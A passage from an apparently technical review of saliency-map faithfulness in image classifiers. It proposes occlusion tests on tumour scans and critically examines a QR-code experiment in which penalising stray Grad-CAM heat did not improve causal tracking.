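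The defence needs evidence that the network's reliance changed along with its heatmap. The most direct test would cover regions chosen without a heatmap. Akter and colleagues already have the tumour outlines, so they could cover the tumour in every test scan, cover an equally large area elsewhere as a control, and compare the two networks. Suppose covering the tumour lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 10 points and the CGC network's by 25, while the control affected both equally. CGC would then have made the classifier depend more on the tumour. If both lost 10 points, CGC would have changed the heatmap without much changing what the classifier relies on.

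This test still uses unnatural images, so a set of scans in which slice level no longer predicts tumour type would be a valuable addition. A network that had learned to use the tumour should lose less accuracy on those scans than one that had not.

### Stray heat and causal influence on QR codes

The closest existing experiment, in *CAMBENCH-QR* (Chakraborty, Dasgupta and Chaurasia, 2025), uses QR codes because their essential parts are known exactly. Three large squares in the corners, called finder patterns, let a scanner locate the code, and thin timing lines give the spacing of the grid. The task was to distinguish pictures with a QR code from similar pictures without one, such as checkerboards.

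Chakraborty and colleagues fine-tuned the last block of pretrained networks in two ways, with cross-entropy alone and with a penalty on stray heat. For pictures that contain a code, the second loss is

$$L=L_{CE}+\lambda\,(h_{out}-\alpha\,h_{in}),$$

where $h_{out}$ and $h_{in}$ are the shares of a normalised Grad-CAM heatmap outside and inside the code, and $\alpha$ sets the reward for heat inside. Unlike CGC, this loss needs the location of the object. They then drew heatmaps with three relatives of Grad-CAM.

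The penalty reduced the share of heat outside the code with all three methods. On a ResNet-50, that share fell from 1.9% to 0.7% with LayerCAM, from 1.2% to 0.2% with EigenGrad-CAM and from 5.5% to 3.9% with XGrad-CAM.

To test whether the heat also tracked causal influence, Chakraborty and colleagues covered the finder patterns or the timing lines and measured how far the "QR code" logit fell. They computed the rank correlation between this drop and the share of heat on the covered part. A correlation of 1 would mean that the more heat a picture has on a part, the further the logit falls when that part is covered.

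| Heatmap method | Finder patterns, plain fine-tuning | Finder patterns, with penalty | Timing lines, plain fine-tuning | Timing lines, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | 0.331 | 0.281 | 0.275 | 0.270 |
| EigenGrad-CAM | 0.329 | 0.316 | 0.325 | 0.305 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.268 | 0.159 | 0.174 | 0.181 |

The correlation was lower with the penalty in five of the six comparisons. This contradicts the claim in Chakraborty and colleagues' discussion that the penalty strengthens the causal alignment. Most of the differences are small and are reported without error bars, so they do not establish that the penalty made the heatmaps less faithful. Still, removing stray heat brought no visible gain in causal tracking. Plain fine-tuning helped more, raising all three correlations for the finder patterns above those of a network with frozen features, for example from 0.180 to 0.331 with LayerCAM.

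The size of the reduction in stray heat is uncertain. In a separate comparison of settings on the ResNet-50, the share of stray heat was between 17% and 22%, many times higher than in the main results. With lambda at zero, $\alpha$ has no effect on the loss, so runs with different values of $\alpha$ should have been equivalent, but the three values gave 20%, 21% and 22%. Raising lambda to 0.25 lowered these to 18%, 18% and 19%, a change not much larger than the variation between those runs. Accuracy stayed between 99.2% and 99.6% throughout.
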